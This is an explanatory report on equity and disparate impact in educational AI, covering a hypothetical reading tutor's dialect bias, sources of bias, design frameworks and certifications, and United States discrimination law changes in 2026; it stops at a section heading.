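# Equity as a Design Requirement for Educational AI, and How to Monitor for Disparate Impact After Deployment

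## What equity and disparate impact mean in educational AI

Educational AI is software that uses statistical models or language models to teach, assess, monitor or sort learners, or to predict their outcomes. Some programs estimate which students will drop out. Others choose a pupil's next exercise, mark essays or monitor exams. One product may serve thousands of schools, so an error that mainly affects one group, such as speakers of a dialect or students with a disability, recurs wherever the product is used.

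Equity in educational AI is the aim that every group of learners can benefit from a tool, which may require different support for different learners. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face has a markedly worse effect on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers can pursue equity from the start of design, but disparate impact often becomes visible only later, in records of learners' outcomes.

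### What the tools decide about a learner

An early warning system flags students whom a model rates as likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can help them. In effect, the system determines which students get a call from an adviser. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) describes two well-known American examples. Purdue University's Course Signals, piloted in 2007, combined grades, academic history, demographic data and activity in the online course system, and put a red, yellow or green light on the student's course page. Georgia State University's GPS Advising, launched in 2012, checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when it detects a problem.

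Adaptive tutors estimate what a student has mastered and pick the next task accordingly. Some skip whole modules, and Kizilcec and Lee (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* that the student may not be told. Tutors built on language models also write the explanations, so they determine how difficult those explanations are. Automated scoring systems assign marks by predicting what a human grader would have given.

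Proctoring software monitors exam candidates, usually through a webcam, and flags possible cheating. AI-writing detectors estimate whether a language model produced a text, and a high score can lead to a disciplinary case. Admissions algorithms rank or screen applicants, often by predicted success. Student-finance algorithms help officials decide who receives aid or whose claim to investigate.

The same statistical error causes different harm in different tools. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, describe a dropout model that misses more of the at-risk students in a disadvantaged group than in other groups, so many who need help never get it. If the model instead wrongly flags too many students in that group, they spend time on help they don't need. In proctoring, a wrong flag can lead to an accusation of cheating.

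### One reading tutor, four terms

A hypothetical AI tutor listens to children read aloud. For every 100 words read correctly, its speech recogniser wrongly marks 3 as errors for speakers of dialect A and 9 for speakers of dialect B. The tutor moves a child up to a harder book when it counts no more than 5 errors per 100 words in a passage. Children who read perfectly will therefore usually move up if they speak dialect A and stay where they are if they speak dialect B.

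The rule is the same for everyone and the software has no information about dialect, so this is disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of group membership. The tutor would do that if it stored each child's dialect and used it to start dialect-B speakers on easier books, or to allow them 11 errors instead of 5 to make up for the recogniser's mistakes. The two changes have opposite purposes, but both make the rule depend on the child's dialect. Kizilcec and Lee explain that American discrimination law separates the two concepts by intent. Whether disparate impact alone is unlawful depends on the country and the statute.

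Equality, in the simplest sense, means giving every child the same tutor, the same amount of time with it and the same pass mark. Equity depends on whether children in both groups can learn from the tutor. Achieving it might mean recording more dialect-B speech and retraining the recogniser, or having a teacher listen to the children the system keeps holding back.

Neither "equality" nor "equity" has a settled meaning. Kizilcec and Lee define both by results. They say a tool achieves equality if two groups gain the same amount, and equity if the group that started lower gains more, so that the gap closes. Levinson, Geron and Brighouse (2022), in *Conceptions of Educational Equity*, count at least five contrasting uses of "equity", including equal resources, equal outcomes for every child, and equal distributions of outcomes across populations. A popular cartoon illustrates equality by giving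 each spectator at a game the same number of crates to stand on, and equity by giving each enough crates to see. Harry Brighouse (2022), in *Conceptions of Equity in Education*, objects that both pictures show equality, the first of a resource and the second of an outcome. A school can't check a vendor's promise of "equity" unless the vendor says which kind it means.

### Aims that pull apart

People who want a fair tutor may want the same treatment for all, equal error rates, equal benefit, narrower achievement gaps, or priority for the learners who are worst off. These goals can lead to different choices, as a hypothetical case shows. Two equally large groups start with average scores of 60 and 40, and a school can buy one of three tutors.

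| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Tutor X | 72 | 46 | 26 |
| Tutor Y | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Tutor Z | 62 | 44 | 18 |

X, Y and Z all treat everyone the same if every child gets the same software. Y is the best choice for equal benefit, and Z is the best for narrowing the gap. If the worst-off group takes priority, X is the best choice because its result of 46 is the highest for the lower-scoring group, even though it widens the gap by six points. Z would leave both groups worse off than X would. But if Z raised the lower-scoring group to 49, it would also become the best choice for the worst off, and the case for X would rest on its higher overall average. A school cannot tell from the gap alone which of these situations it is in.

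Error rates measure how often a tool is wrong about members of each group, not how much students learn, so equalizing them does not settle the choice. Also, when the predicted outcome is more common in some groups than in others, several measures of error cannot all be equal across groups at once.

Tutor X has real counterparts. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, cite several studies of "rich get richer" effects, in which students who arrive knowing more gain more from the software. They suggest that developers build group outcomes into what a system optimises, alongside individual learning. They also raise the objection that a school should not hold back its strongest students to keep a gap from growing. Part of their answer is to keep the class on roughly the same chapter and give fast students deeper problems, or have them tutor classmates,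 so that they keep learning without racing ahead. Where a trade-off remains, they ask that someone make it deliberately. This approach is reasonable, although a student who wanted to reach next year's material would still have to wait.

### Is group-conscious design itself unfair?

The more generous pass mark for dialect-B readers would offset the recogniser's errors on average. But it would also help a dialect-B child whose speech the recogniser already transcribes accurately, and it would not help a dialect-A child with a lisp. The core objection to group-conscious design is that it judges children by a label rather than by how they read. Holstein and Doroudi add that separate provision can stigmatise the people it is meant to help.

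They reply that disparate treatment is everywhere in education, since every adaptive system gives a struggling student more practice than a quick one. But extra practice after wrong answers is based on a child's own performance and needs no group label, so someone can accept all adaptive teaching and still reject separate pass marks for different groups.

Deleting the group label from a model's data does not remove all information about group membership, because other variables can act as proxies for it. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which a classifier identified applicants' gender and household income level from their admissions essays alone. Including the label sometimes helps the disadvantaged group. Kizilcec and Lee report a study of college admissions in which adding race to the model made predictions more accurate and raised the share of Black applicants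 predicted to succeed. The evidence is mixed, though. Of two other studies they cite, one found that demographic data improved predictions of course performance, and the other found that it made no difference to the accuracy or fairness of a dropout model.

Much group-conscious work also leaves the rule for individuals unchanged. Suppose a developer discovers the dialect problem, records more dialect-B speech and retrains the recogniser. The developer has used group data to find a fault, but every child then faces the same recogniser and the same pass mark. The Center for Assessment's *What Is Fair?* makes the general claim that equity is not a zero-sum game. That is true of a better recogniser, but the objection still applies to college places or an adviser's hours, where more for one student can mean less for another.

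Part of the disagreement is about what scores measure. Kizilcec and Lee describe two worldviews from the computer science literature. The first, "what you see is what you get," holds that grades and test scores fairly reflect ability, so students with similar records should get similar decisions. The second holds that groups do not differ in underlying ability, so a difference in scores reflects unequal schooling or biased measurement, and a fair system should correct for it. Fairness statistics cannot show which worldview is right. Public opinion does not fully match either one. In *What is fair?* (2026), a nationally representative American survey experiment, respondents gave more resources to fictitious students who had low incomes or disabilities, but not all other characteristics had that effect.

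### Will AI widen or narrow the gaps?

Holstein and Doroudi ask whether AI will amplify or alleviate inequities in education, but do not give a verdict. AI can bring something like one-to-one tutoring to children who would never otherwise have it, or fill in during a long teachers' strike. It can also give governments an excuse to stop paying for teachers. They argue that access alone does not fix inequities, because better-resourced schools tend to use the same technology in more innovative ways, and free online courses have disproportionately attracted people of high socio-economic status.

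Kizilcec and Lee are more definite about the record so far. They say most studies of educational technology fit the pattern in which everyone gains but the gap widens. The studies they cite for this date from 1998 to 2013, so they describe earlier school and home technology better than they describe current tutors. The exceptions they list, in which the gap stayed constant or narrowed, are all more recent.

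Georgia State is the most striking hopeful case. Dutta relays the university's reports that graduation gaps by race, ethnicity and income narrowed sharply after GPS Advising began, and by some accounts almost closed. But the university also hired more advisers and gave small grants to students with unpaid balances, and Dutta concludes that the model was the smallest part of the system. The results are good evidence that these measures worked together, but they only weakly support the model itself.

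*Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues, 2021) argues that comparing a model's performance between groups is inadequate for confronting the systemic inequities that educational AI reproduces. It singles out Kizilcec and Lee for assuming that the innovation is beneficial in general, which leaves only the distribution of benefits to discuss. The criticism is valid, since a proctoring system could be equally accurate for every group and still be a bad thing to impose on students. The comparisons are still useful, though, because a school that has already bought the system needs to know which students it wrongly flags.

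### Where unequal effects enter

*Algorithmic Bias in Education* (Baker and Hawn, 2022) reviews the evidence and traces bias through the stages of building and using a model. It finds that much of the bias arises outside model training.

Bias can enter through the target, the outcome the developer chooses to predict. College grades are a convenient measure of success, but they also reflect biased marking and unequal resources. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts school violence. If staff record a fight when Black students are involved but ignore the same behaviour by white students, the model will reproduce this bias. It will also appear accurate when tested against those records. Baker and Hawn suggest looking for another variable to predict.

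A dataset can include too few students from a group for a model to work reliably for them. One graduation model drew on data from more than 14,000 students, of whom 44 were indigenous, and its performance for those 44 was very unstable. Data can also leave out context. For example, using grades from Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses taught in American high schools, puts students at a disadvantage if their schools don't offer them.

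The choice of model also matters, because an algorithm that maximises overall accuracy will fit the majority best. Holstein and Doroudi describe work on tutoring systems that fit one model of learning to both fast and slow learners. Slow learners were more likely to move on before they had practised enough. Fitting separate models did not fully solve this problem when the assumed form of the learning curve was wrong.

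*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) assembled more than 17,000 explanations at several levels of difficulty and tested nine language models in the role of teacher. The leading models of the time all showed similar biases. These were largest by income and disability and smallest by sex and race. According to *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), customising a general model for schools leaves some of the biases from its original training in place and may add new ones.

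An interface can disadvantage learners even when all of the system's predictions are right. English-only hints are of little use to a child who does not read English. In one experiment that Holstein and Doroudi cite, African American students showed more scientific reasoning with an on-screen character who spoke African American Vernacular English than with one who spoke mainstream American English.

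Staff then act on the output. Teachers may expect less of a student the system has flagged, and teach accordingly. An admissions officer who distrusts the software may question its predictions only when they contradict a stereotype. Two dashboards built on the same predictions can influence teachers in opposite ways, depending on whether the display challenges or confirms what they already believe about a student. *An AI Governance Framework to Address Algorithmic Bias and Educational Equity*, a more recent review of 46 studies by Maulani, Saripudin and Komaro, likewise identifies unequal deployment by institutions as a source of harm, along with biased data and opaque models.

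### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

A developer can test only on the learners it has data about. Baker and colleagues found that most studies of bias in educational algorithms come from the United States and concern race or sex. They found two studies on disability and none on religion, age, transgender status or the children of migrant workers. Even for the well-studied groups, there is no simple rule that a developer can apply to a new product. Algorithms were typically less effective for Black and Hispanic students, but the more recent studies often found smaller effects. Some studies found that algorithms worked better for female students, and others found that they worked better for male students. Holstein and Doroudi note another gap, because the schools most willing to try an early version tend to be relatively privileged.

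Schools also put tools to new uses. For example, a school might set participation grades with a disengagement detector that was built to help teachers notice bored students and was never tested for grading.

The hardest problem is that a tool in use changes the outcomes it predicts. Dutta observes that if a low score leads a college to give a student less support, the score can cause the failure it predicted, and that accuracy measures will not reveal this. The student did fail, so the prediction counts as correct. When the developer retrains the model on that year's records, her failure becomes part of the data used to score similar students.

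Kizilcec and Lee therefore advise institutions to keep checking the accuracy of predictions and to expect to adjust the model, and *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) recommends periodic re-audits for systems built on language models. For the reading tutor, these checks would look for problems that arise in classrooms. Its recogniser might do equally well on both dialects in a quiet laboratory but still hold dialect-B readers back because their classrooms are noisier, or because teachers correct its mistakes for some children and not for others.

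## Frameworks that make equity a requirement from the start of design

A design framework is a set of principles, questions or steps that a developer works through while building a product. A certification adds an outside body that reviews the developer's evidence and awards a badge. The frameworks below are mostly voluntary, unlike the discrimination laws that also apply.

Governments and international bodies wrote some of these frameworks. The U.S. Department of Education's *Designing for Education with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives companies five recommendations, one of which concerns equity and civil rights. England's Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in schools in January 2026. UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) is mainly for governments and institutions.

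Non-profit groups and researchers wrote the other frameworks. The Edtech Equity Project's *AI in Education Toolkit for Racial Equity* is for American companies whose products reach Black and Brown pupils. The project also issues a racial-equity badge with Digital Promise, another non-profit, which has a broader certification called Responsibly Designed AI. The EDSAFE AI Alliance, a coalition of education and technology organisations, promotes the SAFE framework. *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech* (Benner, Hensley and Garg, 2026) draws on the winners of an education technology competition that The Learning Agency manages. Mangal and Pardos (2024) wrote a practical guide to fairness for people who build predictive models in education.

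| Framework | Requirement on equity | Stage | Proof | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Education guide | Test for discrimination, use representative data | Whole life of the product | None; open questions for the team | Continuous testing |
| England's standards | Test with a diverse, realistic range of users | Design, testing and use | Supplier's risk assessment | Activity logs, alerts to staff, tests of new versions |
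| UNESCO guidance | Validate tools against bias and discrimination | Adoption and use | Criteria for governments to write | Monitoring by governments and institutions |
| The Edtech Equity Project toolkit | Find and reduce racial bias | Every stage of design | The company's own answers | Continuing work with students and teachers |
| Racial-equity certification | Identify points where racial bias could enter | Mainly design | Evidence of the design process | None in the stated method |
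| Responsibly Designed AI | Monitor for bias and reduce it | Development and use | Two biases found, with the changes made | User reports; renewal after two years |
| SAFE | Fairness, as one of four principles | Not tied to a stage | None in the principles themselves | None in the principles themselves |
| Benner and colleagues | Design for varied learners, compare accuracy by group | Whole life of the product | Accuracy by group, shared before a contract | Regular comparison of outputs and outcomes |
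| Mangal and Pardos | Measure and reduce gaps, including for combined groups | Model building | Fairness statistics | Case study uses past records only |

### Government guidance

The American guide adopts a definition of algorithmic discrimination from a 2022 White House document. It covers automated systems that contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" on people because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected trait, so it includes both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Department warned that harm can come from one large decision, such as placement in a course, or from many small decisions about the pace or content of lessons that add up to an unequal chance to learn. For example, if the reading tutor from the previous section misheard a child's words throughout a year, the child could end up several books behind.

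The Department advised developers to collect representative data, choose algorithms carefully, test continuously and allow for human review. For the wider process, it referred them to the four-part risk framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company first makes staff responsible for risk ("govern"). It then identifies the risks that arise in schools ("map"), tracks them through field tests and wider use ("measure"), and decides which to act on first ("manage").

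Some of the advice concerns problems that accuracy tests would miss, because a tutor with identical error rates for every group could still widen gaps. AI products may reach wealthy districts first, or poorly funded schools may rely on cheap AI instead of staff. Richer families may pay for a stronger version at home. Communities that had little part in a product's design may not use it.

The guide imposes no new requirements. It says developers "can" build equity into company culture and "may" set up a review checklist, so a company that did almost nothing could still say it had followed the guide. The Department deliberately left its questions open because federal agencies were still considering their next steps. It also acknowledged that studying every relevant variable is expensive, and suggested prioritizing strong evidence for algorithms that could limit a student's opportunities, which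 is a sensible way to spend a small testing budget.

The Office of Educational Technology, which produced the guide, no longer exists. K-12 Dive reported that in March 2025 the Trump administration told all seven of the office's employees that it was abolishing their jobs and the office. New America's *An Archive of Former Office of Education Technology (OET) Resources* (2025) records that the office's resources were removed too. On December 3, 2026, the Department rescinded 118 guidance documents. Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the Department would no longer rely on them as statements of its policy (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs*).

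Klein (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* that one of the 118 was a Biden-era document on AI bias. This could be the developers' guide, but *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate resource that the Department's civil rights office wrote for schools, also fits the description. The formal status of the developers' guide is therefore uncertain, though companies can still use its advice.

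Another rescinded document had explained how schools could investigate racial disparities under Title VI, the federal law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. According to Modan's *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (2026), the Education Department now calls that document "intentionally misleading". Schools that want to compare a tool's results by race have lost a source of federal reassurance. The Department's newer AI document, *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), sets a priority for its grants.

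England's standards deal mainly with harmful content, security, privacy and children's development, and the 2026 revision added material on manipulation and mental health. On equity, they ask suppliers to test with a diverse and realistic range of potential users and to adjust content filters to users' needs, including special educational needs. A reading tutor could have excellent filters and still transcribe dialect-B speakers' words incorrectly. Testing would reveal this only if the supplier included enough of these speakers and analyzed their results separately.

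UNESCO's guidance recommends that governments develop criteria for checking generative AI for gender bias and discrimination against marginalised groups, and that they protect linguistic and cultural diversity. Its effect depends on the rules each country writes, since a ministry could require vendors to pass a strict approval test or only to sign a short declaration.

### Principles and badges

SAFE stands for safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy. THE Journal's *EdSAFE AI Alliance Relaunched to Promote AI 'Safety' in Education* (2023) describes the fairness part as "bias-free equity and ethics". Taken literally, that is a poor design requirement, because a model can look unbiased on one measure of error and biased on another. SAFE is more useful as an agenda, because listing efficacy alongside fairness reminds buyers that a tool can treat groups alike without helping any of them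 learn.

The alliance has since proposed something easier to test, a benchmark that would assess generative AI against research on learning. Arizona State University's *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026) presents the joint plan. The benchmark would cover 15 domains under three headings: cognitive foundations, pedagogical design and measurement accountability. It is still a proposal, so schools have no results to compare.

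The Edtech Equity Project's toolkit has a narrower subject and more direct instructions. The project's founders tell companies that racial bias can enter a product even if it never collects a student's race, because school data already reflect unequal discipline and academic tracking. A company fills in its own copy of the toolkit, with answers for each stage of design. This can help a team that has never considered the problem, but the company doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside, and the founders warn that the toolkit will not solve every problem.

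The racial-equity certification adds the outside review. Noakes (2021) announced its pilot as the first in a planned series of badges; later badges would cover product improvement and outcomes. Applications opened in 2022. SoapBox Labs, which makes speech recognition for children, was the first company to earn the badge, according to THE Journal's *Digital Promise Launches New Prioritizing Racial Equity in AI Design Product Certification* (2022). Speech recognition was a good first case because its errors can vary with accent and dialect, as in the reading tutor.

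Digital Promise's *Prioritizing Racial Equity Certification* summarises how a product team identifies where racial bias could enter the training of its algorithms, sets up accountability processes and uses specific practices to reduce the risk. Educators must be able to make the final decision about their learners, and the public must be able to find out how the team tried to reduce bias. The summary gives no limit on the difference in error rates between racial groups. Digital Promise still listed the badge in August 2025, but it is unclear whether it still accepts applications or how many companies have earned the badge since SoapBox Labs.

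The newer certification covers bias of any kind, along with privacy, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI* requires an applicant to document how its team has tried to reduce bias from development through to use. The applicant must also give two examples of bias that its monitoring found and describe what it changed. Users must be able to report bias inside the product and override at least one of the AI's decisions or recommendations. The badge expires after two years.

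The scheme's demand for two examples requires a company to have looked for bias, found some and done something about it, so a statement of values isn't enough. However, a developer whose careful tests found only one fault would fall short, and one that found two trivial faults but missed a serious one could pass.

### Learners and teachers in the design team

Several of these frameworks call for developers to design products with the people who will use them, an approach known as participatory design or co-design. Benner and colleagues suggest putting students or teachers on the design team, holding focus groups and showing people early prototypes. The U.S. Department of Education went further and advised developers to involve the people most affected in collecting and interpreting evidence. For example, a developer might assume that children who request few hints are doing well, but the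 children might explain that they could not understand the hints.

The toolkit's founders treat consultation as a continuing relationship with Black and Brown students and teachers. The two certifications have weaker requirements. Both protect some role for educators once the product starts making recommendations, and Responsibly Designed AI gives users a way to report bias. But users can report only the problems they notice, and a child who stays on the same reading level has no way of knowing that the tutor would have moved her up if she spoke another dialect.

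Participation also needs rules about who takes part and what they can change. A team that recruits only from its existing customers may hear mostly from relatively privileged schools. A focus group that meets after the company has chosen the product, the data and the launch date can influence little more than the wording on the screen. The frameworks offer methods for gathering views but much less guidance on what should happen when learners object to the product itself.

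### One framework applied to the reading tutor

Benner and colleagues give enough steps to guide a team from the first meeting to the final disclosure. One of their examples of a core AI task is spotting errors as students read aloud, as the hypothetical reading tutor does. A team building that tutor could apply their advice in this order.

The team begins with the educational problem and the people who have it. It recruits teachers, families and children who speak dialects A and B, and asks what keeps the children from reading harder books. It also asks about internet access, disabilities and home languages. If parents of dialect-B speakers say an earlier product "corrected" their children's normal pronunciation, the team learns of a risk it might not have thought to test.

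Next, the developer defines the core task and how to measure accuracy. It could measure the share of correctly read words that the tutor accepts and set a goal of 95%. Benner and colleagues want developers to explain what their test set contains. This matters here because the recogniser's error rate is 3% for dialect A and 9% for dialect B, so the measured accuracy depends on how much of each dialect is in the test set.

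| Test set of 1,000 correctly read words | Words wrongly rejected | Overall accuracy | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from dialect A, 100 from dialect B | 36 | 96.4% | 97% | 91% |
| 500 from each dialect | 60 | 94.0% | 97% | 91% |

The same recogniser meets the goal on the first test set and misses it on the second. Reporting accuracy for each subgroup avoids this problem, because the figure for each dialect does not change with the mix of dialects in the test set. But Benner and colleagues give English learners and students with individualised education plans (American plans for pupils with disabilities) as examples of subgroups, and a team that copied those examples without talking to families would have no separate figure for dialect.

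The team then has to decide how to fix the recogniser. In the guidelines, unbiased output from generative AI means personalising only by factors such as evidence of learning or a student's interests, not by demographic group. For this tutor, this principle would rule out a lower pass mark for dialect-B speakers but allow the team to retrain the recogniser on more dialect-B speech. The guidelines also call for developers who train their own models to use data that represent the intended users.

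A person reviews the results before the children see them. Benner and colleagues give the example of a teacher who checks AI feedback on an essay before the student receives it. No teacher could check every word a class reads aloud. The team might instead have teachers listen to a recording whenever the tutor is about to hold a child back, which protects children only if the teachers have time to listen.

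During trials, the team measures whether children learn to read better, as well as how accurately the recogniser transcribes their speech. Suggested methods range from quick comparisons of two versions to large randomised trials, preferably with outside researchers. After release, the team regularly compares outputs and outcomes across the groups the tool has data on, and revises the product when it finds a disparity.

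That last condition is difficult for privacy-minded developers, who cannot compare dialects if their tutor stores nothing about them. Under the same guidelines, developers should not collect data without an educational purpose and consent, but they may collect it for continuous improvement. The team could therefore ask a sample of families for permission to record dialect and use it only for testing. If many dialect-B families refuse, the comparison will be weak for the group that raised the concern.

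Finally, the team writes a report for schools. It should cover:

- which features use AI, what data trained the model and what limitations the team knows about;
- accuracy on the core task for each relevant group of students;
- what the team has done to reduce bias, and where a person reviews the output;
- the results of evaluations and accessibility audits, even if an evaluation found no benefit.

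Benner and colleagues want prospective customers to have this information before they sign a contract, and they encourage developers to publish their research results, including negative ones. They do not clearly require a public report of accuracy by group, so a vendor could show those figures to a school district without releasing them to parents or outside researchers. For the reading tutor, the most useful figures to publish would be the 97% and 91% from the first test, next to the figures after retraining.

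### Does a good process produce a fair product?

The main criticism of these schemes, especially the certifications, is that they check what a developer did and not what happened to learners. For example, the reading tutor's developer might find and fix stories that stereotype girls and a voice that mispronounces Spanish names. Those two examples could meet the bias evidence requirement for Responsibly Designed AI while the recogniser still rejected three times as many correct words from dialect-B speakers.

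The override rule has a similar weakness, since a product that makes ten kinds of decisions could meet it by letting teachers change only one. The two-year certification period is also long for AI. The U.S. Department of Education noted in 2024 that a component can be safe when a developer first checks it and then change without notice. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a tutor a month after certification, the tutor may keep its badge for almost two years based on evidence about the old model.

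The criteria of the International Certification of Evidence of Impact in Education (ICEIE, 2024) sort equity evidence into levels. At the first level, a product has inclusive features and its provider shows awareness of bias. At the second, the design must adapt to at least two groups of learners and the provider must show that it has reduced bias. A product could meet this adaptation requirement without teaching both groups well.

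These frameworks rarely set numerical limits on disparities. The only numbers in Responsibly Designed AI are for examples of bias and years of validity. Benner and colleagues tell developers to set an accuracy goal and track it by group, but don't say how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Two companies could follow this advice equally well and release products with very different disparities. Numerical targets are more often set in a specification or contract for a particular tool.

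Defenders of a process-based approach can reasonably reply that one limit for every product would be arbitrary, because an error that gives a child one extra practice question is not comparable to a false accusation of cheating. A new product also has few results to inspect, but a reviewer can examine its data, tests and plans immediately. Good results from a large city district may not hold in a small rural school. Checking the process is also better than checking nothing, since certification can at least push companies to start looking for differences between groups. Education Week's *Why Schools Need to Talk About Racial Bias in AI-Powered Technologies* (2022) quotes Sierra Noakes of Digital Promise, who argued that people who do not break data down by group perpetuate racist systems.

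Digital Promise's *Responsibly Designed AI Certified Products* states that certification is not an endorsement of a product or its efficacy, and that it should help educators narrow down which products to pilot. This is a fair use of a process check, provided that the pilot takes place and compares groups. But Digital Promise's *A New Certification to Empower Informed AI Product Procurement* (2025) encourages districts to build certifications into purchasing for an "extra level of assurance". A district with little time or expertise may rely on that assurance alone.

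There appears to be no published evidence that adopting any of these frameworks changed a product's effects on learners. Benner and colleagues describe their guide as a mix of "proven" and emerging practices, but their case studies explain what developers did without reporting whether gaps in accuracy or learning narrowed. The case most relevant to equity is LessonLoop, a training platform for teachers, whose team defined bias, built a prompt to screen lessons for it and scored the lessons against a rubric. The case study does not report how often the screening was correct or whether students benefited.

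Mangal and Pardos come closest to testing their own framework. They applied it to a model that predicts grades, using records from a large public university, and found that techniques for reducing bias improved fairness, particularly for combined categories such as race with gender. One of these techniques was adversarial learning, which trains a model to predict the outcome while making it hard for a second model to recover the student's group from the first model's output. This is evidence that following the framework's steps can change a model's predictions, but not that advisers would use the predictions differently or that more students would pass.

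To test whether a certification improves equity, researchers could measure error rates and learning gains by group in products that apply for a badge, repeat the measurements a year later and compare the changes with those in similar products that did not apply. Simply comparing certified and uncertified products could overstate the badge's effect, because companies that volunteer may already care more about equity. Certifiers could help by asking every applicant for results by group at the start and again at renewal.

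## What the law requires in the United States, the European Union and Britain

Schools must comply with discrimination law whether or not their vendors followed a design framework. In Britain, a school can break the law by using an AI tool that has unequal effects, even if nobody intended them, unless the school can justify them. The same is true under EU law for effects based on race and ethnic origin. In the United States, the Education Department abolished its rule against unintended racial effects in July 2026. A separate EU law regulates AI systems themselves, but its main duties for educational tools do not start until December 2027.

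### The American rule on unintended effects

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include public schools and most colleges. For decades, federal regulations extended the ban to unintended effects. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, trace the word "effect" to the first Title VI regulations in 1964.

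According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, the department's Office for Civil Rights could investigate a neutral policy that burdened students of one race or national origin more than others. The institution then had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available. If most of the dialect-B speakers who use the hypothetical reading tutor were Black, the office could have asked the school district why it used software with three times the error rate for these children and whether a better product was available.

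The children's families could not have brought that case themselves. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving-licence test only in English. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on unintended effects, though they could still sue over intentional discrimination. After *Sandoval*, enforcement of the effects rule depended on federal agencies, so an administration could weaken the rule by not opening cases.

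The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) took effect on 24 July 2026 and removed disparate-impact liability. According to Nixon Peabody, the rule also removed a duty to take affirmative steps to overcome the effects of past discrimination and a provision that applied the effects test to hiring. Former federal civil rights attorneys told K-12 Dive that districts could expect the department to close or narrow its existing disparate-impact investigations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) had already made the same change to that department's rules. Both rules followed an executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025.

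Intent is difficult to prove when the decision-maker is software. Even a district that keeps using the tutor after learning about the difference may not have acted with intent in the legal sense. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an institution acts with intent when it chooses a policy because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Courts can infer intent from circumstances, including the size of the effect and departures from normal procedure, so a district that hid an audit would still run a legal risk.

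The department issued the rule without asking for public comment. It relied on an exemption for rules about grants, loans and contracts, reasoning that Title VI applies only to institutions that accept federal money. Nixon Peabody expects challengers to argue that the exemption does not apply, or that the department abandoned decades of practice without adequate reasons. In August, members of Congress objected to the lack of a comment period (McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the rule by early December 2026. A court could restore the old text, but would find it much harder to make an unwilling department investigate.

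### Does an effects rule push schools into racial balancing?

In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Education argued that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation, so schools had to consider race and engage in "racial balancing" to avoid trouble. The main example is discipline, where a district that fears an investigation into its suspension rates might punish fewer Black students, or fewer students of any race, whatever they had done. Carolyn Gorman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Walsh (2026), in *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can't Factor Into Student Discipline*, that students find it harder to foresee the consequences of their actions when discipline depends on anything other than their behaviour. She added that poverty and family circumstances also contribute to racial disparities.

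The department also makes a legal argument, citing two Supreme Court decisions. In *Sandoval*, the court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, although it assumed for that case that the effects regulations were valid. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it largely ended affirmative action in college admissions.

Sixty civil rights and education organisations condemned the rule in a joint statement, published in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports their reply that discrimination is not always explicit and that courts have recognised the effects standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that an unjust and unnecessary barrier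 can shut people out much as an explicit racial rule would. Catherine Lhamon, who led the Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that intentional discrimination is harder to prove. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund added that the regulations influenced schools even without enforcement, because districts wrote their policies with a future investigation in mind.

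The department overstates how the old rule worked. A disparity could start an investigation, but a school could justify its policy, and Lhamon said the office sometimes found no unjustified impact. The worry about balancing does not depend on that overstatement, though, because an investigation is a burden even for a school that wins, and the easiest way to avoid one is to make the numbers look even across groups.

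For educational AI, the strength of each side's case depends on the remedy. Lowering the pass mark for one racial group would be balancing in the department's sense, but retraining the recogniser would not. The civil rights groups' case is strongest for faults like the recogniser's, which nobody intended and which a law against only intentional discrimination may never cover.

On 18 August the department went further when Kimberly Richey, its assistant secretary for civil rights, wrote to schools that it is race discrimination "to evaluate the racial outcomes of their discipline policies and to make decisions" because of those outcomes. The California Department of Education's *The Federal Update* describes a narrow exception for remedying specific violations of the law, but not general or long-standing disparities. K-12 Dive notes that such a letter lacks the force of a regulation. Eric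 Duncan of EdTrust, which campaigns against racial inequities in education, told Walsh that the change had no legal backing.

The letter is about discipline, so among AI tools it matters most for proctoring software and AI-writing detectors, whose flags can lead to a cheating case. A college might find that its detector wrongly flags one group's work more often than others'. If it drops the detector for everyone because the flags are unreliable, its reason does not depend on race, and it would be wise to record that reason.

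### What still binds American schools

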